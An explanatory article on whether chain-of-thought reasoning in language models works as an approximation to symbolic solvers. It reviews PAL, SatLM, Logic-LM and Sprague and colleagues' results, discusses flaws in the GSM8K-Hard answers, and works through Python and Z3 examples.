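# Chain-of-thought as an approximation to symbolic solvers

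## Reasoning in text, running a program and calling a solver

Chain-of-thought is the series of intermediate steps that a large language model writes before its answer. Suppose Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and a model is asked how much money she has left. The model can answer "8" at once, or it can first write that the bagels cost $15 and that 23 minus 15 is 8. It can also leave the arithmetic to other software by writing a short program for a computer to run, or equations for a solver, which searches for values that satisfy them.

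Researchers have compared reasoning in text, running a program and calling a solver since the early 2020s. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) concluded that written steps are "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. Others hold that newer models carry out long calculations in text reliably enough, or that the difficulty has moved from calculating to translating the problem into code or solver input. Judging between these views requires knowing which parts of the task each method leaves to the model.

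### Why written steps help a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or groups of digits. In an example from Sprague and colleagues the number 1854 consists of two tokens, "185" and "4". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. This computation is a forward pass: numbers representing the sequence go once through the model's layers, from the first to the last. Software then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and starts another forward pass on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of these single choices:

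$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A language model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one, so if it must answer at once, it cannot spend more computation on the harder one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was partly why language models did badly at long addition and at predicting a program's output. Determining whether this is a limit in principle would require a proof. Their remedy was a "scratchpad", text in which the model writes intermediate results before answering. To add 29 and 57, it writes that 9 + 7 gives the digit 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and then the answer, 86.

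Each written token becomes part of the input to every later forward pass, so the model can read the carry of 1 when it reaches the tens column without having to hold it in its internal activations. A longer problem also gets more forward passes. Nye and colleagues hoped that writing a definite digit at each step would also give small inaccuracies in the model's internal numbers less chance to build up. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. The models failed completely on the longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one, accuracy rose with model size.

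Mistakes spread through the same mechanism. If the model writes a carry of 0 where it should have written 1, the later passes receive the 0 as input. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scratchpads as a persistent working memory that does not constrain or validate the move from one state to the next.

### Direct answers, prompted steps and reasoning models

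A direct answer contains only the answer. Sprague and colleagues got both direct answers and chains of thought from the same model by changing only the prompt, which told it either to answer immediately or to think step by step.

Nye and colleagues mostly had to train their models to use a scratchpad. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large enough model needs no such training. They put eight worked examples before the question, each with a problem, its solution in ordinary sentences and the answer, and the model responded in the same format. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and their accuracy did not improve.

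Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered. They had models replace the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, and accuracy stayed near that of a direct answer. The same happened when the reasoning came after the answer. So, at least in those models, the gain came from writing the intermediate results before the answer, not from the extra tokens alone.

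Reasoning models came later, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Developers train these models to write a long reasoning trace before the final output, in which the model can try an approach, drop it and return to an earlier step. The model still generates the trace one token at a time, with each token feeding into the next forward pass, but it learns to work at length in training and no longer depends on a user's examples to do so. The early experiments on programs and solvers described below all used models from before this change, and their absolute scores are low by current standards.

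### What an interpreter and a solver guarantee

An interpreter is a program that runs code exactly as written. Python's interpreter carries out instructions in order and stores the value of every variable in memory. It counts accurately through hundreds of passes of a loop, and a loop that runs a million times takes no more text to write than one that runs three times. If the code breaks the rules of the language, divides by zero or refers to a variable that doesn't exist, the interpreter stops with an error message.

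The user of an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver declares variables and states conditions on them, without saying how to find the values. SMT extends Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The extension covers integers, real numbers, lists, strings and other kinds of data. Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft that appears in much of this literature, returns one of three results: "sat" if a solution exists, in which case it can supply one, "unsat" if none exists, and "unknown" if it could not determine which. An "unknown" result can happen with nonlinear arithmetic or with statements about all values of a variable.

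These guarantees are strong, but they apply only to the input the software receives. Neither the interpreter nor the solver has access to the question a person asked. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) write in *PAL* that the interpreter's result is correct "given the right program".

### Two small problems

Sprague and colleagues take the first example from GSM8K. Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, how many people were there?

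Let $x$ be the true number. Courtney's figure is 20% above it, so $1.2x = 48$ and $x = 40$. It is easy to take 20% off Courtney's figure instead:

```python
people = 48 * 0.8
```

This program is valid and runs without error, returning 38.4. (Python prints 38.400000000000006 because its standard floating-point numbers cannot store 0.8 exactly, so even "exact" execution is exact only by the rules of the language.) The correct program, `48 / 1.2`, returns 40, but nothing in the two runs shows which program is right.

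A person might notice that 38.4 people is absurd. If the number of people were declared to be an integer, a solver given the mistaken equation would return "unsat". But catching the error this way would be luck, because if Courtney had said 60, the same misreading would give 48, which is a whole number, when the right answer is 50.

The second problem is a constraint satisfaction problem, where the task is to find values that obey every stated rule. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. Ann is somewhere to the left of Bob. Cy is not in chair 1. Cy is next to Ann.

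The solution in text is short. Cy is not in chair 1, and neither is Bob, since Ann sits to his left. So Ann is in chair 1. Cy is next to her, in chair 2, and Bob is in chair 3.

A Python program can try all six seatings and print the ones that fit:

```python
from itertools import permutations

for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1 and abs(cy - ann) == 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
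```

It prints `1 3 2`. For Z3, the same rules look like this:

```python
from z3 import *

ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
s = Solver()
for person in (ann, bob, cy):
    s.add(person >= 1, person <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(ann, bob, cy))
s.add(ann < bob)
s.add(cy != 1)
s.add(Or(cy == ann + 1, cy == ann - 1))
print(s.check(), s.model())
```

The result is "sat", with Ann in 1, Cy in 2 and Bob in 3.

Planning means deciding what steps to take, including setting the problem up as equations, code or constraints. Execution means carrying out those steps and keeping track of their results. Writing `48 * 0.8` instead of $1.2x = 48$ is a planning error, while writing the correct equation but solving it as $x = 38$ would be an execution error. Using an interpreter to carry out the steps removes only the execution error.

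In the Python version of the seating puzzle, the model still does much of the planning, because it has to come up with the idea of trying every order. That works for three people but is impractical for fifteen, who can sit in about 1.3 trillion ways. With Z3, the model states the rules and the solver determines how to search for an answer. The model's remaining task is formalization, which means translating ordinary language into something a machine can process.

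Only some formalization errors are visible in the solver's output. If the model takes "left of" to mean "immediately left of", no seating fits and Z3 returns "unsat", which is a useful warning. If it omits the rule about Cy and Ann, two seatings fit, but Z3 returns only one, and the error stays hidden unless someone excludes that seating and runs the solver again. If it omits the `Distinct` line, which the puzzle leaves unstated because everybody knows that people don't share chairs, three assignments fit, and in two of them somebody shares. If it negates the last rule, so that Cy must *not* be next to Ann, Z3 returns the only seating that fits (Ann, Bob, Cy), which is wrong, and gives no warning.

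Language models working in text make both kinds of error. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems by Google's LaMDA. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right apart from a calculation slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. A program interpreter would have fixed some of the first group but probably very few of the second.

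### Where the program and solver methods came from

Two groups proposed in November 2022 that models should write programs instead of calculating. For PAL (program-aided language models), Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University took the worked examples that others had used for chain-of-thought and rewrote the steps as Python. For Olivia's bagels, an example program sets `money_initial = 23`, `bagels = 5` and `bagel_cost = 3`, multiplies the last two to get the money spent, and subtracts that from the first. The examples leave out the final answers because the interpreter computes them. With Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, PAL solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 65.6% for chain-of-thought.

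Chen, Ma and colleagues made much the same proposal in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022) and argued for it at more length. They pointed out that language models make arithmetic mistakes, cannot solve difficult equations, and are inefficient at repetition. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting fifty in a row right is $0.9^{50}$, about half a percent. Their programs could also call SymPy, a Python library for algebra, so a model could write down a cubic equation for an interest rate and have the library solve it. Across eight sets of word problems and financial questions, the average gain over chain-of-thought was about 12 percentage points. The method kept some reasoning in text. For a question about when two trains that left at 11 would meet, the program might return 2.05 hours, and the model then worked out the meeting time in words.

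Both methods still have the model choose the order of the steps, and the right order isn't always obvious. *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers* (He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Bob tells Alice that if she gives him 3 apples and then takes half of his apples away, he will have 13 left. If $a$ is the number he has now, this translates directly into $(a + 3)/2 = 13$, so $a = 23$. A step-by-step calculation has to work backwards, doubling 13 and then subtracting 3. The chain-of-thought and the PAL program both added 3 to 13 and doubled the sum, which gives 32. He-Yueya and colleagues had the model write only variables and equations and passed these to SymPy. On 222 problems from algebra textbooks, this scored 76.3%, against 56.2% for the better of two PAL prompts.

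*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from equations to logical constraints in general, using Z3 as the solver. It splits the work into three parts, separating "parsing" (translating the problem) from planning, which makes the difference between the methods easy to see. Logic-LM and LINC, also from 2023, divide the work in the same way.

| Method | Translating the problem | Choosing the steps | Carrying them out |
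|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Model, unwritten | Model, unwritten | Model, unwritten |
| Chain-of-thought | Model, in text | Model, in text | Model, in text |
| PAL, Program of Thoughts | Model, in code | Model, in code | Interpreter |
| SatLM, Logic-LM, LINC | Model, in constraints or logic | Solver | Solver |

SatLM's advantage was largest on problems where choosing the steps was hard. On GSM8K problems that involve systems of equations, it scored 69.4%, compared with 43.4% for programs and 46.5% for chain-of-thought. On GSM8K as a whole, where most problems already give the information in the order the calculation uses it, programs did about as well as SatLM.

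*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used different solvers for different kinds of problem. Z3 handled questions from the American law school admission test, and a constraint satisfaction package handled puzzles about the order of objects, such as five books on a shelf with the blue one to the right of the yellow one. On these ordering puzzles, GPT-4 scored 75.3% with chain-of-thought and 87.6% with the solver. But on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial deduction problems that need only simple forward steps, GPT-4 scored 98.8% with chain-of-thought and 83.2% with Logic-LM.

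LINC uses Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". The model translates the premises and a proposed conclusion into this language, and the prover returns True, False or Uncertain. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 98.3% with this method on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated deduction problems, 26 points above chain-of-thought. On FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in more natural language, the two methods scored about the same. One of LINC's failures on FOLIO resembles the missing `Distinct` line. The premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The model did not state that Harry is a person, so the prover returned Uncertain.

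### The pipeline, step by step

In outline these systems all work the same way, and the seating puzzle can serve to follow one through.

1. The prompt contains the puzzle and usually a few worked examples that pair a problem with its code or constraints. Some prompts also explain the grammar of the formal language.
2. The model writes a program or a set of constraints. Meaningful names such as `ann` make no difference to the interpreter, but they help the model: with random letters for names and no comments, PAL fell below chain-of-thought on some tasks.
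3. Ordinary software extracts the code from the model's output and runs it.
4. The run produces a result or an error. If the model has written `|cy - ann| == 1`, as a mathematician would, Python stops with a syntax error.
5. After an error, the system can put the faulty code and the error message into a new prompt and have the model try again. The model now writes `abs(cy - ann) == 1`, and the program runs.
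6. If no attempt succeeds, the system falls back on some other way of answering, or gives no answer.

In its original experiments, PAL ran each program once, with no retry. Logic-LM has the fullest version of the retry loop, which repeats until the error messages stop or the attempts run out. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, the loop raised the share of formulations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the share of those that gave the right answer barely changed, going from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages show where the grammar is broken, but as Pan and colleagues note, a valid formulation can still be incorrect. In one of their cases, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote a constraint that was grammatical but wrong.

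A solver gives somewhat more warning of a bad translation than an interpreter does. SatLM treats contradictory constraints, and constraints with more than one possible answer, as signs of a bad translation, and gives no answer. On the systems-of-equations problems, it gave no answer to 10%, either for these reasons or because of an error. It was right on 77% of the problems it answered, while the program-based method was right on 45% of those it answered. But SatLM still gave a wrong answer with no warning on 20.6% of all the problems. Since Z3 does not make arithmetic mistakes, nearly all of these must come from mistranslations.

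The choice of fallback when a solver cannot read the model's output affects the published scores. LINC draws ten translations of each problem, discards those the prover cannot read and takes a majority vote among the rest. Sprague and colleagues guessed at random on multiple-choice questions and otherwise counted the answer as wrong. Logic-LM falls back on chain-of-thought. On the law school questions, before any retries, GPT-4 produced constraints that ran in only 32.6% of cases and got 60% of those right, so about 20 of Logic-LM's 43 percentage points came from the solver and the other 23 from chain-of-thought.

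## The view that chain-of-thought is a poor but general substitute for a solver

Logic-LM needs its fallback because a solver cannot work with constraints it cannot parse, while a model reasoning in text can attempt any question. Sprague and colleagues call chain-of-thought "universal" in that sense, and "poor" because an interpreter or a solver usually did even better on the problems where written steps help most.

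A model can use chain-of-thought on any question, but doing so does not always improve the answer. Sprague and colleagues found that it does little for questions of common sense, reading or general knowledge, for which no solver exists. Their case against relying on it is that it helps mainly where better software is usually available.

The dilemma holds only if the gains from chain-of-thought fall mainly on problems a solver could handle, they come more from execution than from planning, and solvers score higher on those same problems. The evidence that the gains are concentrated in this way is strong, but the evidence that solvers score higher is much more mixed than the phrase "poor (but universal)" suggests.

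### What makes a problem symbolic

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it can be grounded in a "natural, well agreed-upon" formal system. The product 12 × 4 belongs to arithmetic, and a syllogism belongs to first-order logic. For such a problem there is a function $f$ that turns the question $q$ into a formal expression $S$, and a solver that turns the expression into an answer:

$$S = f(q), \qquad \hat{a} = \mathrm{solve}(S)$$

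In the seating puzzle, $q$ is the text about Ann, Bob and Cy, $S$ is the list of Z3 constraints, and Z3 solves them. A chain-of-thought has to perform both functions in one stretch of text.

Their example of a non-symbolic problem comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The question is where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. Somebody could write this in predicate logic or simulate the water, but people would not all naturally pick the same formalization.

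Many problems fall between symbolic and non-symbolic. MuSR, a set of long stories with questions about them, includes murder mysteries in which the murderer is whoever had the motive, the means and the opportunity. That rule is easy to formalize, but deciding whether a quarrel counts as a motive takes common sense, so $f$ has to add information that isn't in the story. Sprague and colleagues call such problems semi-symbolic and treat the distinction as a spectrum.

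### Where written steps raise accuracy

Sprague and colleagues first reviewed existing work, starting with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, and keeping the 516 that mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice. Of these, 110 compared it with direct answers on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons. They left out models fine-tuned to write steps, systems with external tools, and methods that query the model several times. If a paper included several prompts, they used the best one for chain-of-thought and the best one for direct answers.

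The tasks fell into 14 categories, grouped by type without regard to the scores. Chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. It added 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across these three categories, average accuracy rose from 45.5% without chain-of-thought to 56.9% with it. Across the other eleven, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

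Even the 0.7-point gain overstates the advantage of chain-of-thought, because writing out steps uses more computation. In Sprague and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o's answer to a GSM8K question began after 28 characters on average when the model answered directly, and after 1,035 when it reasoned first. A fair comparison would give direct answering as much computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

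Some tasks outside the three categories did gain a lot, and for these the looseness of "natural" and "agreed-upon" matters. The largest of these gains was on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that are mostly algorithms, arithmetic and logic under other names, so counting it as symbolic seems right. Sprague and colleagues also discuss a set of moral questions that each describe two scenarios and ask about both. They say the answer is in essence a symbolic combination of two simpler ones. This is less convincing, because they offered the explanation after seeing the gain, and by that standard almost any two-part question would count. They simply accept a few other outliers, such as rating dialogues or having a model state its confidence, as exceptions.

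Their own experiments, on 20 datasets and 14 models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed the same pattern. Averaged over the models, chain-of-thought raised accuracy from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematical datasets and from 45.2% to 56.1% on symbolic ones. The gains were smaller on knowledge questions (73.3% to 77.5%), "soft" reasoning about texts (58.3% to 60.3%) and common sense (74.8% to 75.7%). The mathematical average includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, on which the models scored about 24% with or without chain-of-thought, roughly the same as guessing. On the other three mathematical datasets, the average gain was about 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K.

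The models may have seen the test questions in training, which could distort these numbers. Sprague and colleagues reply that memorization would help direct answering most, because a model can recite a memorized answer without deriving it. Memorization would then shrink the gap between chain-of-thought and direct answering on mathematics, but the measured gap is very large.

The harder cases for the dilemma are in MuSR. Writing out steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 87.6% on the murder mysteries, and from 45.3% to 67.6% on stories about where people believe an object to be. No off-the-shelf solver can take these problems, because the main difficulty is in reading the story. Chain-of-thought also produced statistically significant gains for 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several facts in a row. So for some problems, chain-of-thought is both useful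 and difficult to replace. These problems are a small share of the benchmarks that Sprague and colleagues chose, but they may not be a small share of the questions people actually ask.

### The equals-sign test

Chain-of-thought slightly improves scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, from elementary mathematics to medicine. To find out which questions the improvement came from, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions and responses to predict when written steps would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The classifier's most useful feature was the character "=", and checking whether the question or the model's response contained it worked as well as the whole classifier.

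They then split the gain by this test. According to the abstract, direct answers are almost as accurate as chain-of-thought when there is no equals sign, and according to the introduction, as much as 95% of MMLU's total gain comes from questions with one. That figure is near the top of a wide range. In the appendix, this share runs from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62% over the 14 models. On MMLU Pro, a harder version with more calculation, the share varies less, from 50.7% for Mistral 7B to 97.9% for Gemma 2 9B, with a median of about 89%.

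The low shares on MMLU are less damaging than they look, because only 10.3% of its questions contain an equals sign. For GPT-4o, chain-of-thought added 4.2 points overall, and 2.4 of those came from questions with an equals sign. That works out to a gain of about 23 points on those questions and 2 points on the others. For Llama 2 7B, the weakest model in the study, the same calculation gives a gain of 5 or 6 points on both kinds of question.

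The test is also awkward as a definition of symbolic reasoning because it depends on the model's response as well as the question, so it partly measures whether the model wrote an equation. Nobody can apply it until the model has written its steps, which limits its use for deciding when to skip them.

### Separating planning from execution

Where chain-of-thought helps, the steps might help a model set up the problem or carry out the calculation. To separate these two effects, Sprague and colleagues ran models in five settings, each with worked examples in the prompt.

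1. The model answers directly.
2. It uses ordinary chain-of-thought.
3. In "plan + direct solver", it writes a formal plan and then states the answer at once. The plan is a Python program for mathematics and a logical specification for logic.
4. In "plan + CoT solver", it writes a formal plan and then works through it step by step in text.
5. In "plan + tool solver", it writes a formal plan and software runs it. They used PAL with a Python interpreter for mathematics and SatLM with Z3 for logic.

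The third setting would score about as well as the fourth if a good plan were all a model needed, and the fourth would score about as well as the fifth if models executed plans in text as well as software does. The comparison is imperfect because the tool setting used PAL's and SatLM's own prompts, so the software may have run a different plan from the one the model worked through in text.

They ran the settings on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Hard, which has the same questions with one number in each swapped for a much larger one. For logic they used FOLIO and ContextHub, whose problems express formal logic in simple sentences and have three possible answers. ContextHub's deductive problems ask what follows from given facts, and its abductive problems ask the model to reason back from an outcome. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

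| Setting | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | ContextHub, abductive | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 58.9 | 69.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| Plan + direct solver | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Plan + CoT solver | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| Plan + tool solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 73.9 | 70.0 |

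On GSM8K, writing a program and then stating the answer without working through it is only 3 points better than answering directly. Working through the same kind of program in text adds another 52 points. So, as Sprague and colleagues say, nearly all of the benefit of written steps in word problems comes from execution.

This is less true of logic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.0% on the deductive ContextHub problems when it answered directly and 55.8% when it first wrote a specification. Working through the specification in text raised the score only to 64.8%, so most of the gain came from having a plan. Llama 3.1 70B's FOLIO scores in the five settings all lie within 4.4 points of each other, although FOLIO is as symbolic as any dataset in the study.

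The case for tools rests on results from two benchmarks, GSM8K-Hard and ContextHub. On GSM8K-Hard, which uses large numbers, running a program instead of reasoning in text raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 47.8% to 68.0%. On ContextHub's deduction problems, using the Z3 solver raised the same model's accuracy from 67.5% to 91.7%, and GPT-4o mini's from 59.2% to 90.7%.

### Where the tool loses

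Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought "rarely outperforms" tools on these problems. Their full results, for four models on five datasets, don't fully support this. The table gives the tool's score minus the chain-of-thought score, in percentage points, with the share of plans that failed to run in brackets.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
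| GSM8K | +3.6 (8.6%) | −6.1 (1.3%) | −1.7 (0.4%) | −3.7 (1.5%) |
| GSM8K-Hard | +23.9 (8.9%) | +25.5 (1.2%) | +20.2 (0.5%) | +18.2 (1.4%) |
| ContextHub, deductive | +22.6 (27.8%) | +11.2 (11.8%) | +24.2 (9.8%) | +31.5 (7.8%) |
| ContextHub, abductive | +35.3 (35.8%) | +30.8 (9.7%) | +11.7 (4.2%) | −2.2 (10.3%) |
| FOLIO | −4.9 (46.8%) | −2.5 (28.6%) | −2.4 (16.7%) | −7.8 (25.1%) |

The tool beats chain-of-thought in 12 of the 20 comparisons, and its margins are wider when it wins than when it loses. Its average over all twenty is 70.8%, against 59.4% for chain-of-thought. But chain-of-thought does better on FOLIO for every model, and on GSM8K for three of the four.

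The two losses have different causes. On FOLIO, between 16.7% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 46.8% (Mistral 7B) of the specifications did not run. Sprague and colleagues read failed outputs and found that the models had not followed the format of the formal language. They chose to score each failure as a random guess, which earned a third of the credit on average.

If random guesses were right on a third of the FOLIO problems that failed to run, then Llama 3.1 70B was right on about 77% of the ones that ran, and GPT-4o mini on about 72%. Both are a little above the same model's score in text. A system that fell back on chain-of-thought whenever the solver failed, as Logic-LM does, would have beaten plain chain-of-thought for all four models, provided the failed problems were no harder than the rest. They were probably somewhat harder, so this estimate is optimistic. FOLIO is also small. The percentages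 all fit a set of 203 problems, so the tool lost by only five problems for each of the two Llama models. It seems the two methods were about even on FOLIO and the tool scored lower because of the scoring rule.

On GSM8K, by contrast, almost every program ran. Even if every failed program had been correct, the two Llama models and GPT-4o mini would still have scored lower with the tool than with text. The programs were valid and the interpreter was exact, so the remaining gap comes from planning, with the models setting up more problems wrongly in Python than in prose. The fourth setting also supports this. Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.7% when it had to write a program first and then do the arithmetic itself, compared with 86.4% with ordinary chain-of-thought. One possible reason is that a program fixes the whole plan before any number is computed, while a model reasoning in text can notice an impossible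 result, such as 38.4 people, and reconsider.

A gap of one or two points on GSM8K is weak evidence, though. *KisMATH* (2025) reports a check of 1,000 randomly chosen test questions, in which 11 had wrong official answers and 9 were ambiguous. The check started from disagreements between the official answers and OpenAI's o3 model, so it would have missed any error on which the two agreed. With about 2% of the questions faulty, Llama 3.1 70B's scores of 96.1% in text and 94.4% with an interpreter are both close to the ceiling, so the interpreter had hardly any execution errors left to remove.

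### How reliable GSM8K-Hard is

The clearest mathematical evidence for tools therefore comes from GSM8K-Hard, which makes the quality of that dataset important. About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so Gao and colleagues built GSM8K-Hard, as part of their work on PAL, to test whether models could handle larger ones. They replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits.

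On the new questions, Codex's accuracy fell by more than 42 points with chain-of-thought, to 23.1%, but by only about 11 points with PAL, to 61.2%. To find out whether the large numbers had disrupted the model's reasoning or only its arithmetic, Gao and colleagues compared its written steps on both versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them, the reasoning was nearly identical apart from the numbers. One question, which asked for the price of a $3,921,772.0722 bag after a 5% discount, shows the kind of execution error the dataset was meant to catch. The model correctly decided to take 95% of the price but got the product wrong by about $5,000.

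The problem is the official answers. Changing a number in the question changes the answer, and recalculating 1,319 answers by hand would have been a lot of work. So for the 71% of questions that PAL had solved in their original form, Gao and colleagues put the new number into PAL's program and ran it. For the rest, they sampled more programs until one solved the original question, and they worked out only the last 50 answers themselves. This assumes that a program that gets the original question right is a correct program. They checked 25 programs by hand and found all of them correct, which is reassuring, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

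A correct program can also produce an absurd answer. One question describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, 12 of them red. The rink has 2 fewer green cars than red ones and 3 times as many blue cars as green ones, and the question asks how many are yellow. The GSM8K-Hard version changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738 but keeps the total at 75, so a program written for the original question returns −46,593,607 yellow cars.

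Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *MARIO*, object to the dataset on these grounds, pointing to negative numbers of cups and fractional people. They argue that such questions favour methods that run code without checking whether the result makes sense. Their own model, which mixes text with code, sometimes computed the official answer but then left it out or rounded it to a whole number, and so was marked wrong. They advise against using the dataset until someone fixes it. They had some stake in this, since their 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on GSM-Hard and a comparable code-centred model scored 56.0%. They also don't say how many questions are faulty. But the bumper car example comes from Gao and colleagues' own appendix, so the fault is real. Reasoning Machines' copy of the dataset on Hugging Face is listed as last updated in January 2023, a year before this complaint, so Sprague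 and colleagues probably tested on unrepaired questions.

An interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits, so a correct program should still work when the numbers grow. Yet in their results, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy with the tool fell from 94.4% on GSM8K to 68.0% on GSM8K-Hard, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 90.5% to 70.4%. Arithmetic errors cannot explain these drops. The cause could be wrong official answers, or models changing their programs because the story had stopped making sense.

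The dataset still has some value. Llama 3.1 70B lost 48 points in text and 26 with the interpreter. If the problems that lowered the interpreter score lowered the text score equally, only the model's own arithmetic can explain the remaining 22 points or so. The same subtraction gives between 20 and 32 points for the other three models. If Liao and colleagues are right that the faulty questions lower text scores more than code scores, the true figure is lower. So execution errors with large numbers were a serious weakness of these models, but the size of the interpreter's lead on GSM8K-Hard is uncertain.

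A more recent result is another reason to be careful with altered versions of GSM8K. In 2024, researchers at Apple reported that adding an irrelevant clause to a question made models fail. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in 2026 with newly generated clauses, using two automated auditors to remove any that were not really irrelevant. One auditor kept 12% of the clauses and the other kept 36%, but with either set the drops in accuracy were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

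ContextHub is better evidence for the solver, because the solver's advantage there doesn't depend on recalculated answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, about 90% of the specifications for the deductive problems ran, and about 98% of those gave the right answer after allowing for the random guesses. When the same model reasoned in text, it got only two thirds of the problems right. But ContextHub's simple sentences follow formal logic closely, which makes them among the easiest to translate. On FOLIO, which is worded more naturally, the solver had no advantage.

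### A claim about prompted models

None of the 14 models in the study was a reasoning model, and all of them wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. The newest was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, released a month before OpenAI's o1-preview. The detailed results for the five settings cover only four models, the strongest of which were GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

Sprague and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, and the abstract still describes chain-of-thought as falling short of a symbolic solver. The abstract covers only chain-of-thought "via prompting". They advised having models answer directly when written steps add nothing, which saves computation, and pairing models with solvers on symbolic problems whenever possible.

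For everything else, they recommended moving beyond prompting to search, to several models working together, or to models fine-tuned more heavily to write out their reasoning. That last option led to reasoning models, which are the main basis for the rival view that text is becoming a reliable way to execute a plan.

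## The view that text reasoning is becoming a reliable executor

How long interpreters keep their advantage in calculation depends on how often models make errors when they work in text. Interpreters don't make these errors, but models' error rate can fall, and once it is low enough the difference will no longer matter for most tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case that text reasoning is becoming a reliable executor, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They were replying in part to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Apple researchers reported that reasoning models collapse on longer versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models follow the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so they evidently have the right plan. They conclude that the models fail at execution, because even a tiny chance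 of error per step makes a mistake likely in a long enough task.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Let $p$ be the step accuracy, the chance that a model carries out any one step correctly. Sinha and colleagues assume that $p$ is the same at every step, that errors are independent of each other, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing $H$ steps without an error is then $p$ multiplied by itself $H$ times. The horizon length is the $H$ at which this chance falls to a chosen level $s$:

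$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this is $-0.6931 / -0.01005$, or 69 steps. For $p = 0.999$ it is 693. The table rounds up to whole steps.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 |
| 99% | 69 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 224 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 2,232 |

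Near $p = 1$, $\ln p$ is almost exactly $-(1 - p)$, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Small gains in accuracy therefore add many more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps, while going from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, adds 624.

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step can do tasks twice as long, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a point. On a single-step test, progress therefore seems to be slowing, which is the "illusion" in Sinha and colleagues' title. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the 50% horizon of leading models on software tasks was doubling about every seven months. METR measures horizons in human working time, not steps, but under the formula this kind of growth is compatible with ever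 smaller gains in per-step accuracy.

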